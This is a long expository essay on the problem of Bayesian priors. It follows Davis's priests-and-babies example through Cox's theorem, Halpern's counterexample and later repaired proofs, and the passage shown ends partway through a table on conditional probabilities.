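# Whether Cox's theorem and Bayesian conditioning can guide the choice of a prior model

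## Two similar samples that call for different models

In Bayesian inference, a reasoner handles uncertainty by giving each statement a number between 0 and 1, higher for more credible statements, and revising these numbers as evidence comes in. Probability theory supplies the rules for keeping the numbers consistent, and many of its users cite Cox's theorem, a 1946 result, as proof that a rational reasoner must follow these rules. But to apply them, the reasoner must already have numbers before the evidence arrives. Philosophers call the question of what should govern those starting numbers the problem of the priors.

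The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) illustrated the problem with two imagined psychology experiments in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*. In the first, an experimenter finds people who do not know that all Roman Catholic priests are men, tells them that the world has about 400,000 priests, and shows them photographs of three, one at a time, all male. Before the first photograph and after each one, the experimenter asks how likely it is that all Roman Catholic priests are male. The second experiment is the same except that the photographs show babies born in Brazil last year, again all male, and the question is how likely it is that every baby born there last year was male.

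Nobody ran either experiment, and the argument hardly requires it. A sensible person who sees a few photographs of priests, all men, will take seriously the idea that all priests are men, but the same number of photographs of Brazilian babies, all boys, will not persuade that person that all Brazilian babies are boys. The evidence has the same form in both cases, a short run of males from a very large population, so the difference must come from what the person already believed.

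### Conditioning, with a population of four

A *proposition* is anything that is either true or false, such as "the third priest is male". The most important one here is "all members of the class are male", written Φ, which is an example of what philosophers call a universal generalization. To calculate with propositions, a reasoner lists possibilities of which exactly one must hold, and treats each proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. A *probability* assignment gives each possibility a non-negative number, with the numbers summing to 1, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the numbers given to the possibilities in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*).

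Suppose a population consists of four people. There are sixteen possible assignments of sex to these people, from all male to all female. A reasoner who sees no difference between the sixteen gives each a probability of 1/16, so Φ also has a probability of 1/16. Three photographs then show that the first three people are male.

The *conditional probability* of a hypothesis H given evidence E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E. E holds in two of the sixteen possibilities, and Φ holds in one of those two, so the probability of Φ given E is 1/16 divided by 2/16, or one half. *Conditioning* means adopting that figure as the new probability of Φ once E is known. The reasoner removes every possibility that E rules out and scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The sixteen probabilities from before the photographs are the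 *prior*.

A second reasoner starts with the number of males, which can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and gives each count a probability of 1/5. Only one arrangement has four males, so its probability is 1/5. Four arrangements have exactly three males, and the reasoner divides that count's 1/5 equally among them, giving each 1/20. After the three male photographs arrive, only two arrangements are still possible, the one with four males (1/5) and the one in which only the last person is female (1/20). The first is four times as probable as the second, so the probability of Φ is now 4/5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents the same sixteen descriptions and five counts in its account of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

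Both reasoners spread their probability evenly and condition correctly on the same evidence, but one arrives at 1/2 and the other at 4/5. They differ in their *prior model*, a full probability distribution over everything they might observe, which contains more than the probabilities for each person separately. Both reasoners initially gave each of the four people an even chance of being male, but they disagreed about how much one person's sex indicates about another's. That difference showed only when the photographs came in.

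For larger populations it is easier to work with *Bayes' theorem*, which follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives, with the notation slightly changed, it reads:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The term P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, is called the *likelihood*. The name is awkward because in everyday English "likelihood" would fit the left-hand side just as well.

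### A model for the priests

Davis proposes a prior, Model A, for the person looking at priests. Let F be the fraction of priests who are male. The person has no reason to treat the sexes differently and thinks it quite possible that the priesthood is open to only one sex, so F = 1 (all male) and F = 0 (all female) each get a probability p that is not very small. The remaining 1 − 2p is spread evenly over the fractions in between. The person also assumes the photographs are a random sample, or at least were chosen without regard to sex.

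Now let k photographs all show men, with k at least 1. If F = 1, this was certain to happen, and that case contributes p × 1 to the probability of the evidence. If F = 0 it could not happen, and the contribution is nothing. If F has some value x in between, the likelihood is x multiplied by itself k times. Averaging that over all values of x from 0 to 1 yields 1/(k+1), so the in-between fractions contribute (1 − 2p)/(k+1). Bayes' theorem then yields:

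P(F = 1 | k males) = p / [p + (1 − 2p)/(k+1)] = (k+1)p / (1 + (k−1)p)

With p = 0.1, the probability that all priests are male is 0.20 after one photograph, 0.33 after three and 0.60 after eleven. Davis's own formula has a second term because the population is finite, so all 400,000 priests could be male by luck even if each had a probability slightly below 1 of being male. This term is too small to change any of these figures.

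Davis finds this learning somewhat slow, since people generalize boldly from a handful of cases, but thinks that the model is "doing the right kind of thing". A larger p makes the learning faster. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, recount that in 1933 the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with one third on "all", one third on "none" and one third on everything between. That is Model A with p = 1/3, and the formula then reduces to (k+1)/(k+2), which gives 0.80 after three photographs and 0.92 after eleven. The photographs give no reason to start with one third rather than one tenth. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects similarly to a related prior of Jeffreys's with a single lump of probability at 1, because the size of the lump is arbitrary and impossible to infer from the data.

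### Why an even spread is not enough

A prior that drops the lumps and spreads all the probability evenly over F, which amounts to setting p = 0, fails badly for the priests. It is the second reasoner's prior from the population of four.

Under the flat prior, the probability that k randomly chosen priests are all male is 1/(k+1), and the probability that all n priests are male is 1/(n+1). Since the second event implies the first, the probability of Φ after k male photographs is their ratio, (k+1)/(n+1). With n = 400,000 and a thousand photographs, all of men, this is about 0.0025. The person would have to see about 200,000 priests, all male, for the probability of Φ to reach 1/2.

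The trouble comes from counts just short of 400,000. If 399,900 of the 400,000 priests were male, a run of a thousand male photographs would still have a probability of about 0.78, so the run is hardly evidence against that count. (Davis's paper prints 399,000 here, but that count would give a probability of only about 0.08.) Hundreds of nearby counts make the photographs nearly as probable as an all-male priesthood does, and the flat prior gave each of them the same initial probability as "all".

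Augustus De Morgan noticed the same thing in 1847, in a passage quoted by Wagenmakers and colleagues. If 100 instances have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds under a flat prior are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing. De Morgan thought the calculation sound and the result "at variance with all our notions". The philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the finite version in 1918, using balls in an urn. He found, to general surprise according to Zabell (1989), that the chance of the next ball matching all the earlier ones depends on the size of the sample and not on the size of the urn. So after a thousand male priests, the probability that the next one is male is 1001/1002 under the flat prior, whether the world holds two thousand priests or 400,000. A person with this prior quickly becomes confident about the next case but learns very little about the general law.

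The remedy was to set aside some prior probability for the law itself. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit the idea to three articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. Model A does this at both ends of the scale. It works because someone who wanted general laws to be learnable put lumps of prior probability there.

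### A model for the babies

Model B is simpler. Each individual is male or female independently of all the others, with probability 1/2, like the toss of a fair coin. Every complete list of n sexes then has the same probability, 2^−n, just as each of the sixteen lists did for the first reasoner above. The probability of k males in a row is 2^−k. Dividing one by the other gives the probability that all n are male once k photographs have shown males:

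P(Φ | k males) = 2^−(n−k)

For a population of 400,000, the probability of Φ starts out as a decimal point followed by about 120,000 zeros, and a thousand photographs of males remove only about three hundred of those zeros. Each photograph doubles the probability, but only because it leaves one fewer person who might be female. The people still unseen are exactly as likely to be female as before, because under independence one person's sex carries no information about another's.

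The first photograph doubles the probability of Φ under Model A as well. Φ implies that the first person is male, and both models give that a prior probability of one half, so conditioning on it divides the probability of Φ by one half. The models differ in what they imply about everyone else. The table uses p = 0.1 for Model A and a population of 400,000 for Model B.

| Male photographs seen | Model A: next one male | Model A: all male | Model B: next one male | Model B: all male |
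|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2^−400,000 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2^−399,999 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2^−399,997 |
| 11 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2^−399,989 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 2^−399,900 |

Long before Davis, Rudolf Carnap considered and rejected the prior behind Model B in his 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic*. He granted that it looks natural to treat all complete descriptions of the individuals as equally probable before any experience. But under this prior, the probability that the next case is positive is 1/2 whether a hundred, fifty or none of the first hundred cases were positive. Carnap wrote that adopting such a prior would mean deciding "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

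That verdict is plainly right for the priests. Someone who held Model B could see that 399,999 priests were all male and still give the last one an even chance of being a woman. For the babies, Davis instead concludes that Model B is appropriate, "or at least much more nearly so than model A". Davis takes Brazilian births to be about five million a year and thinks 2^−5,000,000 is not unreasonable as the prior probability that all of them were boys. Model A is absurd here, because a person who held it with p = 0.1 would start with a one in ten chance that every baby born in Brazil last year was a boy, and the same chance that every baby was a girl. After eleven photographs, that person would think an all-male year more likely than not.

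Model B is preferable here because people already know a good deal about the sexes of babies. This reason has little to do with the even-handedness that Carnap was examining. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane used nearly the same example in 1932, in a passage that Etz and Wagenmakers reproduce. He remarked that in almost all scientific problems, past study of similar populations gives a rough idea of the prior. For the proportion of females in the population of any large area, he said, the prior is quite small outside 0.4 to 0.6.

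Haldane's version is also a little more flexible than Model B, which fixes the chance of a male at exactly one half whatever the data. Davis supposes that someone who really accepted the photographs as a random sample (most people would sooner suspect the experimenter) would eventually ask, "What in the name of God is going on in Brazil?" Someone who held strictly to Model B would never have reason to ask. So even for the babies, Model B is an approximation that works well for a handful of photographs but poorly for several thousand.

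### Davis's claim

Each model is sensible for one set of photographs and absurd for the other. Yet both obey every rule of probability in both experiments, and a person who picked the wrong one could still condition flawlessly on every photograph. Davis compares this person with the subjects of a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The subjects judged it more probable that a certain woman was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which breaks the rule that a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts. Davis argues that someone who used Model A for the babies or Model B for the priests would be far more irrational, in the ordinary sense of the word, than those subjects were.

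Davis concludes that Cox's theorem offers no guidance about which model to use in which experiment. In the version posted to arXiv in October 2013, Davis says the same of the maximum entropy principle, the rule of choosing the most evenly spread distribution that satisfies the stated constraints, and also considers an overarching model that mixes A and B. In the version on the New York University website, which lacks both passages, Davis acknowledges building the two models by first asking what a sensible subject would answer and then finding a model that produced that answer. Davis suspects that anyone modeling such cases would do the same. If so, the judgment about priests and babies came before the probabilities that are supposed to explain it.

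This worry is older than Cox's theorem. Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, set out to prove that no known principle of probability could justify the confidence people place in well-established inductions, "unless some further premise about the physical world be assumed". Broad (1920), in *The Relation between Induction and Probability*, added that the usual assumptions about equally probable cases do not provide that justification either. Broad was asking what could justify induction at all. Davis's pair of cases poses a narrower and in a way more awkward problem, because the reasoner should generalize freely from one sample and hardly at all from another that looks just like it.

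A defender of Bayesian methods could reply that the two viewers have different information. One knows a great deal about how a baby's sex is determined, and the other knows that religious offices sometimes exclude one sex. A reasoner who conditioned on all of this might arrive at something like Model B for the babies and Model A for the priests without further help. But background knowledge can favor one model over another only if an earlier prior already connects that knowledge with the sexes of priests and babies, which raises the question of where the earlier prior came from. Maximum entropy might supply it, or might only move the choice into the constraints. The question is whether Cox's theorem and conditioning, with or without maximum entropy, can tell a reasoner which prior model to start from in a given situation, or whether someone has to choose the model before any of them can be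 used.

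## What Cox's theorem assumes and proves

The physicist Richard Cox published his theorem in 1946 and developed it in a 1961 book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference*. Many accounts of probability start from frequencies in an "ensemble", a large collection of similar cases such as repeated throws of a die. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999) quotes Cox's aim of basing probability theory instead on "two quite primitive notions" that appeal to common sense and don't mention an ensemble. Rules with that foundation would apply to any statement, including those that don't describe a repeatable trial, such as "all priests are male".

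The physicist E. T. Jaynes later based a textbook, *Probability Theory* (1996), on the theorem. He imagines designing a robot that reasons about propositions from incomplete information, and asks which rules to give it.

### The requirements

Write (A | K) for the plausibility of A given information K. A *plausibility* here is just a number that is higher for more credible statements. It need not lie between 0 and 1, and nothing yet makes it a probability. Cox and Jaynes ask four things of it:

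- The plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. So there is a function F with (A and B | K) = F[(A | K), (B | A and K)].
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. So there is a function S with (not A | K) = S[(A | K)].
- When a reasoner can reach a conclusion by several routes, every route leads to the same number.

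The plausibility of "A and B" cannot be determined from the separate plausibilities of A and of B alone, as Jaynes shows with an example about eyes. The next person you meet may well have blue eyes, may well have black hair, and could easily have both. A blue left eye and a brown right eye are also each quite plausible, but hardly anyone has the two together. The plausibility of both also depends on how plausible B is given A. According to Jaynes, Myron Tribus worked through the eleven possible combinations of inputs in 1969 and found that all but two violate common sense in some extreme case. The remaining two are the formula above and the same formula with A and B exchanged.

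Jaynes also requires agreement with common sense. In particular, F should be continuous, and making either input more plausible should make "A and B" more plausible, unless the other input is impossible. The proof depends heavily on these conditions. Jaynes further requires that equal states of knowledge receive equal plausibilities, but this requirement is not used to derive the rules.

### From "and" to multiplication

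Take three statements A, B and C. Let x be the plausibility of A, y that of B given A, and z that of C given A and B. There are two ways to find the plausibility that all three are true. A reasoner can first form "A and B", with plausibility F(x, y), and then add C. Or the reasoner can first form "B and C" given A, with plausibility F(y, z), and then combine it with A. It is the same statement either way, so the fourth requirement yields

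F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Mathematicians call this the *associativity equation*, and Jaynes traces work on it back to Niels Abel in 1826.

Ordinary multiplication satisfies this condition. The earlier reasoner, who spread probability evenly over the number of males in a population of four, gives a probability of 1/2 to the first person being male, 2/3 to the second being male if the first is, and 3/4 to the third being male if the first two are. Multiplying these numbers yields 1/4, whichever pair the reasoner starts with. If F(x, y) were instead the average of x and y, the condition would fail, because starting with the first pair would yield 2/3 and starting with the last pair would yield about 0.60.

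Multiplication is not the only rule that passes, however. Suppose the reasoner grades statements by their odds, meaning the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. The three numbers are now 1, 2 and 3, and the rule for "and" becomes F(x, y) = xy/(1 + x + y). Starting with the first pair, F(1, 2) = 1/2 and then F(1/2, 3) = 1/3. Starting with the last pair, F(2, 3) = 1 and then F(1, 1) = 1/3. The two routes agree, and odds of 1/3 are the same thing as a probability of 1/4. (Certainty has infinite odds, so strictly this scale needs an extra mark at the top.)

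The odds rule is equivalent to converting each number x to x/(1 + x), multiplying the results, and converting back, so it is multiplication on a relabelled scale. *Regraduation* means relabelling a scale by a strictly increasing function, as in changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The core of Cox's proof is that every well-behaved solution of the associativity equation becomes multiplication after a suitable regraduation.

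To see why, we can pick some plausibility t between impossibility and certainty and combine it with itself repeatedly. Because F is associative, the result depends only on the number of copies of t, not on how they are bracketed, so combining the result for two copies with the result for three gives the result for five. We then relabel the result for n copies as (1/2)^n. Combining two results adds their numbers of copies, which is the same as multiplying their new labels. For example, on the odds scale with t = 1, the results for one to four copies are 1, 1/3, 1/7 and 1/15, and their new labels are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Continuity lets us fill in the levels between these, starting with the one that gives t when combined with itself. Since F is strictly increasing, different levels get different labels.

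Cox's 1961 proof, which Jaynes reproduces, reaches this result by calculus. Let F₁ and F₂ be the rates at which F changes with its first and second inputs, let G be the ratio F₂/F₁, and let v stand for F(y, z). Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and to y, and eliminating the factor that the two results share, leaves

G(x, v) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y)

The right-hand side does not contain z, so the left-hand side cannot depend on z either. From this it follows that the product G(x, y) × G(y, z) does not depend on y. That is possible only if G(x, y) = r × H(x)/H(y) for some function H and constant r. Integrating then shows that w(F(y, z)) = w(y) × w(z)^r, where w(x) is the exponential of the integral of 1/H(x). Putting this back into the associativity equation forces r to equal 1, so

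w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)

For the odds rule, G(x, y) equals x(1 + x) divided by y(1 + y). So H(x) = x(1 + x) and w(x) = x/(1 + x), the usual conversion from odds to probability.

The product rule also constrains the values of w for certain and impossible propositions. If A is certain, "A and B" is as plausible as B, so w(B) = w(A) × w(B), and w(A) must be 1. If A is impossible, so is "A and B", and w(A) = w(A) × w(B) for any plausibility of B, so w(A) must be zero or infinity. Jaynes chooses zero by convention, since taking reciprocals turns one scale into the other.

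### From "not" to addition

The remaining step is to find S, the function that turns the plausibility of A into that of "not A" and now acts on the regraduated numbers w. S must fall continuously from 1 to 0 as its input rises from 0 to 1, and applying it twice must return the original number, because "not not A" is A. Many functions meet these conditions, so Cox needed another equation to narrow them down.

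It comes from calculating "A and B" in two ways. By the product rule, w(A and B) is w(A) times w(B | A). The plausibility of B given A is S applied to that of "not B" given A, which by the product rule again is w(A and not B)/w(A). So

w(A and B) = w(A) × S[w(A and not B) / w(A)]

Exchanging A and B must yield the same number. Now choose the statements so that "not B" implies A. Then "A and not B" is simply "not B", and "B and not A" is simply "not A". Writing x for w(A) and y for w(B), the two calculations agree only if

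x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y)

In the population of four, let A be "the first person is male", with probability 1/2, and let B be "at least one of the first two is female", with probability 2/3. If B is false, the first two are both male, so A is true, as the equation requires. With S(x) = 1 − x, both sides equal 1/6, which is the probability that the first person is male and the second female. The function S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) also falls from 1 to 0 and returns the original number when applied twice. But with the same x and y, the left side is 3/14 and the right side is 2/9, so it does not satisfy the equation.

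By looking closely at how S approaches zero near certainty, Jaynes turns the condition into a differential equation. Its only solutions with S(0) = 1 are

S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m)

for some positive number m. In other words, w(A)^m and w(not A)^m always add up to 1. If m is 2, for instance, a statement and its negation might have the values 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares are 0.36 and 0.64. The exponent makes no real difference, because a reasoner can relabel every w as p = w^m. Products stay products when every factor is raised to the same power, so p obeys both rules:

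p(A and B | K) = p(A | K) × p(B | A and K)

p(not A | K) = 1 − p(A | K)

The rule for "or", p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B), follows from these two because "A or B" is the negation of "not A and not B". The probability that at least one of the first two people is male is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3, or 2/3. If A and B cannot both be true, the last term is zero and the probabilities add.

### What the theorem establishes

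Cox's theorem shows that, when its conditions hold, some increasing function (a regraduation) turns plausibilities into probabilities. The plausibilities themselves need not be probabilities. For example, someone who reasons in odds always violates the usual sum rule but makes no mistake. Regraduation cannot remove the error made by the subjects of Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, who ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", because an increasing function never changes which of two statements ranks higher.

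The rules connect plausibilities to one another. Jaynes notes that four basic statements can be combined into sixteen complete descriptions and 65,536 different propositions, and that the plausibilities of the sixteen descriptions determine those of all the other propositions. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) describes Cox's axioms as addressing only how to calculate one probability from another.

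Cox's theorem is false without the regularity conditions on F and S, but recent papers often present it as if it needed little beyond the informal requirements. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes probability, apart from a free choice of exponent, as "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths". *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies the theorem to a dispute about legal proof, in which one side holds that courts compare the plausibility of rival accounts rather than calculate probabilities. It argues that the two sides need not conflict, because any assignment of plausibilities that meets basic requirements of coherence maps onto probabilities.

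### A scale with three marks

Halpern describes a 1990 example by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. The example has both of the required functions, but no regraduation makes it a probability.

A reasoner with only three marks shows how this can happen. It gives 0 to statements that its information rules out, 1 to statements that the information establishes, and 1/2 to everything else. Suppose it knows only that a ball is red, blue or green. "The ball is not green" gets 1/2, "the ball is red" given that it is not green gets 1/2, and "the ball is red" also gets 1/2. The rule for "and", which takes the smaller of the first two marks, works here and in every other case, as does the rule for "not". But if a regraduation replaced 1/2 with some probability q, the product rule would require q × q = q. Then q would have to be 0 or 1, which already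 stand for impossibility and certainty.

The function that returns the smaller of two numbers satisfies the associativity equation, so consistency between routes does not by itself lead to multiplication. Cox excluded this function by assuming that F is twice differentiable, and other authors exclude it by assuming that F is strictly increasing. The three-mark reasoner violates the second assumption, because making B certain given A need not raise the plausibility of "A and B". Many people would count that as a defect, but this is a judgment about how finely a reasoner ought to grade statements, and it goes beyond avoiding contradictions.

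*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) drops the condition and requires only that F never decrease. It then treats the choice between the smaller number and the product as what separates probability from *possibility theory*, in which "A or B" is as possible as the more possible of the two. But the paper also keeps Cox's function for "not", which in possibility theory would force every statement's value to be 0 or 1. Since "A or not A" is certain, either A or "not A" would have to be fully possible, and the negation rule would then make the other impossible.

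### Halpern's counterexample

*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) shows that strengthening the conditions on F does not guarantee that plausibilities can be regraduated into probabilities. In Halpern's example, F has derivatives of every order and is strictly increasing wherever neither input is 0. S(x) is 1 − x, and the plausibilities of mutually exclusive statements add. Even so, no regraduation makes the system a probability.

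The example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Each has a weight, and the plausibility of one set given another is, almost always, the share of the second set's weight that falls inside the first. That would be an ordinary probability. Halpern then makes one tiny change. When the given information leaves all three members of the last group open, a small amount δ of weight (in the units of that group) moves from its first member to its second. In each group, one can go from all three members down to the first two, and from there to the first alone. Each descent determines one value of F:

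| Group | Relative weights | Value of F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | F(11/19, 5/11) = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | F(11/19, 3/11) = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | F(5/19, 3/5) = (3 − δ)/19 |

The result of combining 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 depends on which pair is combined first. Starting with the first pair, group 2 gives 5/19, and group 4 then gives (3 − δ)/19. Starting with the last pair, group 1 gives 3/11, and group 3 then gives 3/19. The results differ by δ/19, so F is not associative. Any system that can be regraduated into a probability has an associative F, so this system cannot be regraduated into one.

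The reasoner in the example never contradicts itself. It would face the two conflicting answers only if three statements had successive plausibilities of exactly 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, and no three statements about the twelve possibilities do. Cox's argument about routes establishes the associativity equation only for triples of numbers that actually occur, and finitely many possibilities produce only finitely many triples. Solving the equation requires it to hold for all triples, or at least for triples packed closely enough that continuity covers the rest.

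Halpern at first thought that Cox had overlooked this. Paul Snow then pointed out that the 1946 paper explicitly assumes associativity for all numbers. Halpern accepted the correction but didn't think it made the theorem more acceptable. Any associative F with continuous second derivatives becomes multiplication after a change of scale, whether or not F describes belief, so assuming associativity for all numbers assumes much of what the theorem was supposed to prove. Cox also needed the equation for S to hold for all numbers, and Halpern finds it hard to see that equation as a natural requirement.

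The example matters little in practice. Its plausibilities differ from a genuine probability by at most δ, which can be arbitrarily small, and Halpern conjectures that every system meeting Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to one that can be regraduated into a probability. He says all this implies "not much" about using probability, because there are other justifications for it. But the example does undermine the claim that consistency alone forces a reasoner to use probability.

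### Repairing the theorem

Halpern regarded the 1994 version by the logician Jeff Paris as the only correct and rigorous proof that stated all its assumptions. Paris had remarked that when one fills in the details of Cox's proof, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost". Besides a continuous and strictly increasing F and a decreasing S, Paris assumes a density condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1 and any margin of error, there must be four statements, each implying the one before, such that the plausibilities of the second, third and fourth, each given the statement before it, match the three numbers within that margin. The associativity equation then holds for triples arbitrarily close to any given triple, and continuity extends it to all of them.

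Density requires infinitely many possibilities. The population of four has sixteen, and 400,000 priests have 2^400,000, which is enormous but still finite. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, complain that Paris's theorem does not apply even to a roll of two dice, and they group Kevin Van Horn's 2003 version with it. (Van Horn's theorem of 2017, which yields particular numbers, is a separate result.)

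One way around this is to enlarge the set of possibilities by adding an unlimited supply of fair coin tosses to the priests. The reasoner can then form statements with plausibilities as finely spaced as necessary. Halpern gives a version of the theorem like this, but objects that it makes the reasoner assign plausibilities to events that nobody wanted to consider. Another version applies the same F and S to every subject a reasoner might think about. Each subject can then be finite, as long as the subjects together supply all the triples. Halpern finds this perhaps the most reasonable addition and thinks it fits what Cox and Jaynes had in mind. It still rules out anyone who uses only finitely many degrees of plausibility.

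Terenin and Draper replace density with "consistency under extension". This axiom requires that, for any system of plausibilities satisfying their other axioms, a reasoner can consider a second, separate run of the same situation and combine the two runs using the same F. This rules out Halpern's example, because a reasoner can take 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 from three separate runs and chain them together, and the two ways of grouping them under F give different results. The imaginary runs are independent of one another, but the axiom does not imply that successive photographs of priests are independent.

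Terenin and Draper also claim to prove, rather than assume, that F is strictly increasing. The three-mark reasoner is a counterexample to that step. With finitely many possibilities, it satisfies all five of their axioms, provided their continuity axiom allows plausibility to stay the same as a statement becomes weaker. Repeating the situation does not rule this reasoner out, because two independent open questions taken together are another open question, also marked 1/2. Terenin and Draper's version must therefore still explicitly assume that F is strictly increasing.

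*New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability* (Dupré and Tipler, 2009) does not assume associativity, continuity or density. It extends plausibility from statements to unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, and gives each a "plausible value". A statement is treated as a quantity that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The main axiom, strong rescaling, is that when the units change, plausible values convert in the same way as the quantities themselves. If the plausible value of the temperature is 20 degrees Celsius, it must be 68 degrees in Fahrenheit. The negation rule follows because the quantity for "not A" is 1 minus the quantity for A.

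Dupré and Tipler derive the product rule from a payment of X that someone receives only if A is true. They assume that, for a given A, the plausible value of this conditional payment depends on X only through the plausible value of X given A. If X is a known sum, say 10, then by rescaling the conditional payment is worth 10 times the plausibility of A. It must be worth the same when X is uncertain but its plausible value given A is also 10. Taking X to be the quantity for a second statement B gives the product rule.

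In an earlier and longer paper, *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, Dupré and Tipler (2006) argue that Halpern's counterexample violates rescaling and therefore fails wherever plausibility has a natural meaning independent of scale. They consider the proof's shortness a virtue. The proof is short because the axioms make a plausible value behave like an average. The median of an unknown quantity also rescales with every change of units, but it violates the assumption about conditional payments. For example, suppose A has probability 0.6. A certain 10, and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, both have a median of 10 given A. If each pays only when A is true, the first still has a median of 10, but the second has a median of 0 because its chance of paying out is 0.36. The proof therefore assumes from the start that degrees of belief should behave like averages,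 which a reader may doubt.

Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, starts by assigning statements values that may be negative or complex, as some calculations in quantum physics require. Surace assumes that every finite collection of statements sits inside a larger one and that the values agree when one passes between them, and proves that some regraduation makes the values of mutually exclusive statements add. Ordinary probabilities are the special case that remains stable when one restricts attention to a smaller collection. Like several of the repairs to Cox's proof, this derivation relies on fitting a finite set of statements into something larger.

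### Whether plausibility is a single number

All the versions that start from Cox's requirements represent each plausibility by one real number. Halpern points out that this makes any two beliefs comparable, because two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

The example of the priests shows why someone might object. Under Model A, the probability that all priests are male depends on p, for which Davis used 1/10 and Jeffreys 1/3. A cautious person might report a range instead of choosing between these values. After three photographs of male priests, the range would run from 0.33 to 0.80. Because it includes one half, this person would decline to say whether it is more plausible that all priests are male or that a fair coin will land heads. They would not call the two equally plausible either, since slightly better evidence about the priests would break a tie, whereas the range would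 still include one half. Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability, measures uncertainty with intervals of this kind.

Jaynes replies that a robot must store each plausibility as a definite physical quantity, such as a voltage, so real numbers are "practically forced on us". But a machine that can store one number can store two, which is enough to represent an interval. He also replies that the theory is not about human minds. He grants that people's attitudes have many dimensions and asks only whether a consistent theory with one number per proposition is possible. That is a fair defence of the project, but it means the theorem proves only that a reasoner who uses single numbers and meets the other assumptions must use probabilities.

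Jaynes's most ambitious reply is that theories based only on comparisons, such as "A is more plausible than B", eventually lead to the same results. Halpern's example casts doubt on this claim. With small changes, it also refutes Terrence Fine's 1973 theorem about comparative probability, even though Fine assumed that all beliefs can be ranked. Halpern and Nir Friedman have developed a theory in which some plausibilities may not be comparable, and they use it to study default reasoning and belief revision. Halpern notes that Jaynes also conceded, in an appendix, that partially ordered plausibilities might be a reasonable alternative to traditional probability theory.

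## Why the theorem leaves the starting probabilities open

Cox's theorem cannot help a reasoner choose between Model A and Model B, because neither model breaks any of the theorem's requirements. This is true even if the reasoner accepts all of its assumptions, including the disputed conditions on F and S.

### Every probability function passes

The conditional probabilities of any probability function that gives every possibility a positive number can serve as plausibilities. Each plausibility is then a single number. The probability of "A and B" is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, so F is multiplication. The probability of "not A" is 1 minus the probability of A, so S(x) is 1 − x. Different routes to a conclusion agree because they all add the numbers for the same set of possibilities.

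This works whatever the numbers are. For the population of four, someone could write down sixteen positive numbers at random, divide each by their total, and have a system that meets all of Cox's informal requirements. The earlier reasoner who spread probability evenly over arrangements meets them too, and so does the one who spread it evenly over counts. With 400,000 priests, Models A and B meet the requirements for the same reason.

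The conditions that later authors added to repair the proof don't distinguish between the models either. Both models fail Paris's density condition because the population is finite, and both satisfy it once the reasoner adds an unlimited supply of fair coin tosses. A participant in the online discussion *Is the objectivity of plausibility assignments assumed in the Jaynes-Cox formulation* calls Cox's result an existence proof rather than a uniqueness proof.

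### How much the rules allow

Davis illustrates how wide this freedom is. Suppose a reasoner cares about some conclusion X and might learn any of six pieces of evidence. The reasoner could end up with any of 64 sets of evidence, from none of the six to all of them, and X has a conditional probability given each set. According to Davis, any assignment of values between 0 and 1 to these 64 probabilities is consistent with the axioms of probability.

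Two pieces of evidence are enough to show how this can be. Let A and B each have a probability of 0.1, and let the probability that both are true be 0.001. X starts at 0.5, and learning either A or B alone raises it to 0.9. One might expect A and B together to raise it further still, but a reasoner can consistently hold that they lower it to 0.01:

| Which evidence is true | Probability | Part where X is true | Part where X is false |
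|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 |
| Only A | 0.099 | 0.08999 | 0.00901 |
| Only B | 0.099 | 0.08999 | 0.00901 |
| Neither | 0.801 | 0.32001 | 0.48099 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

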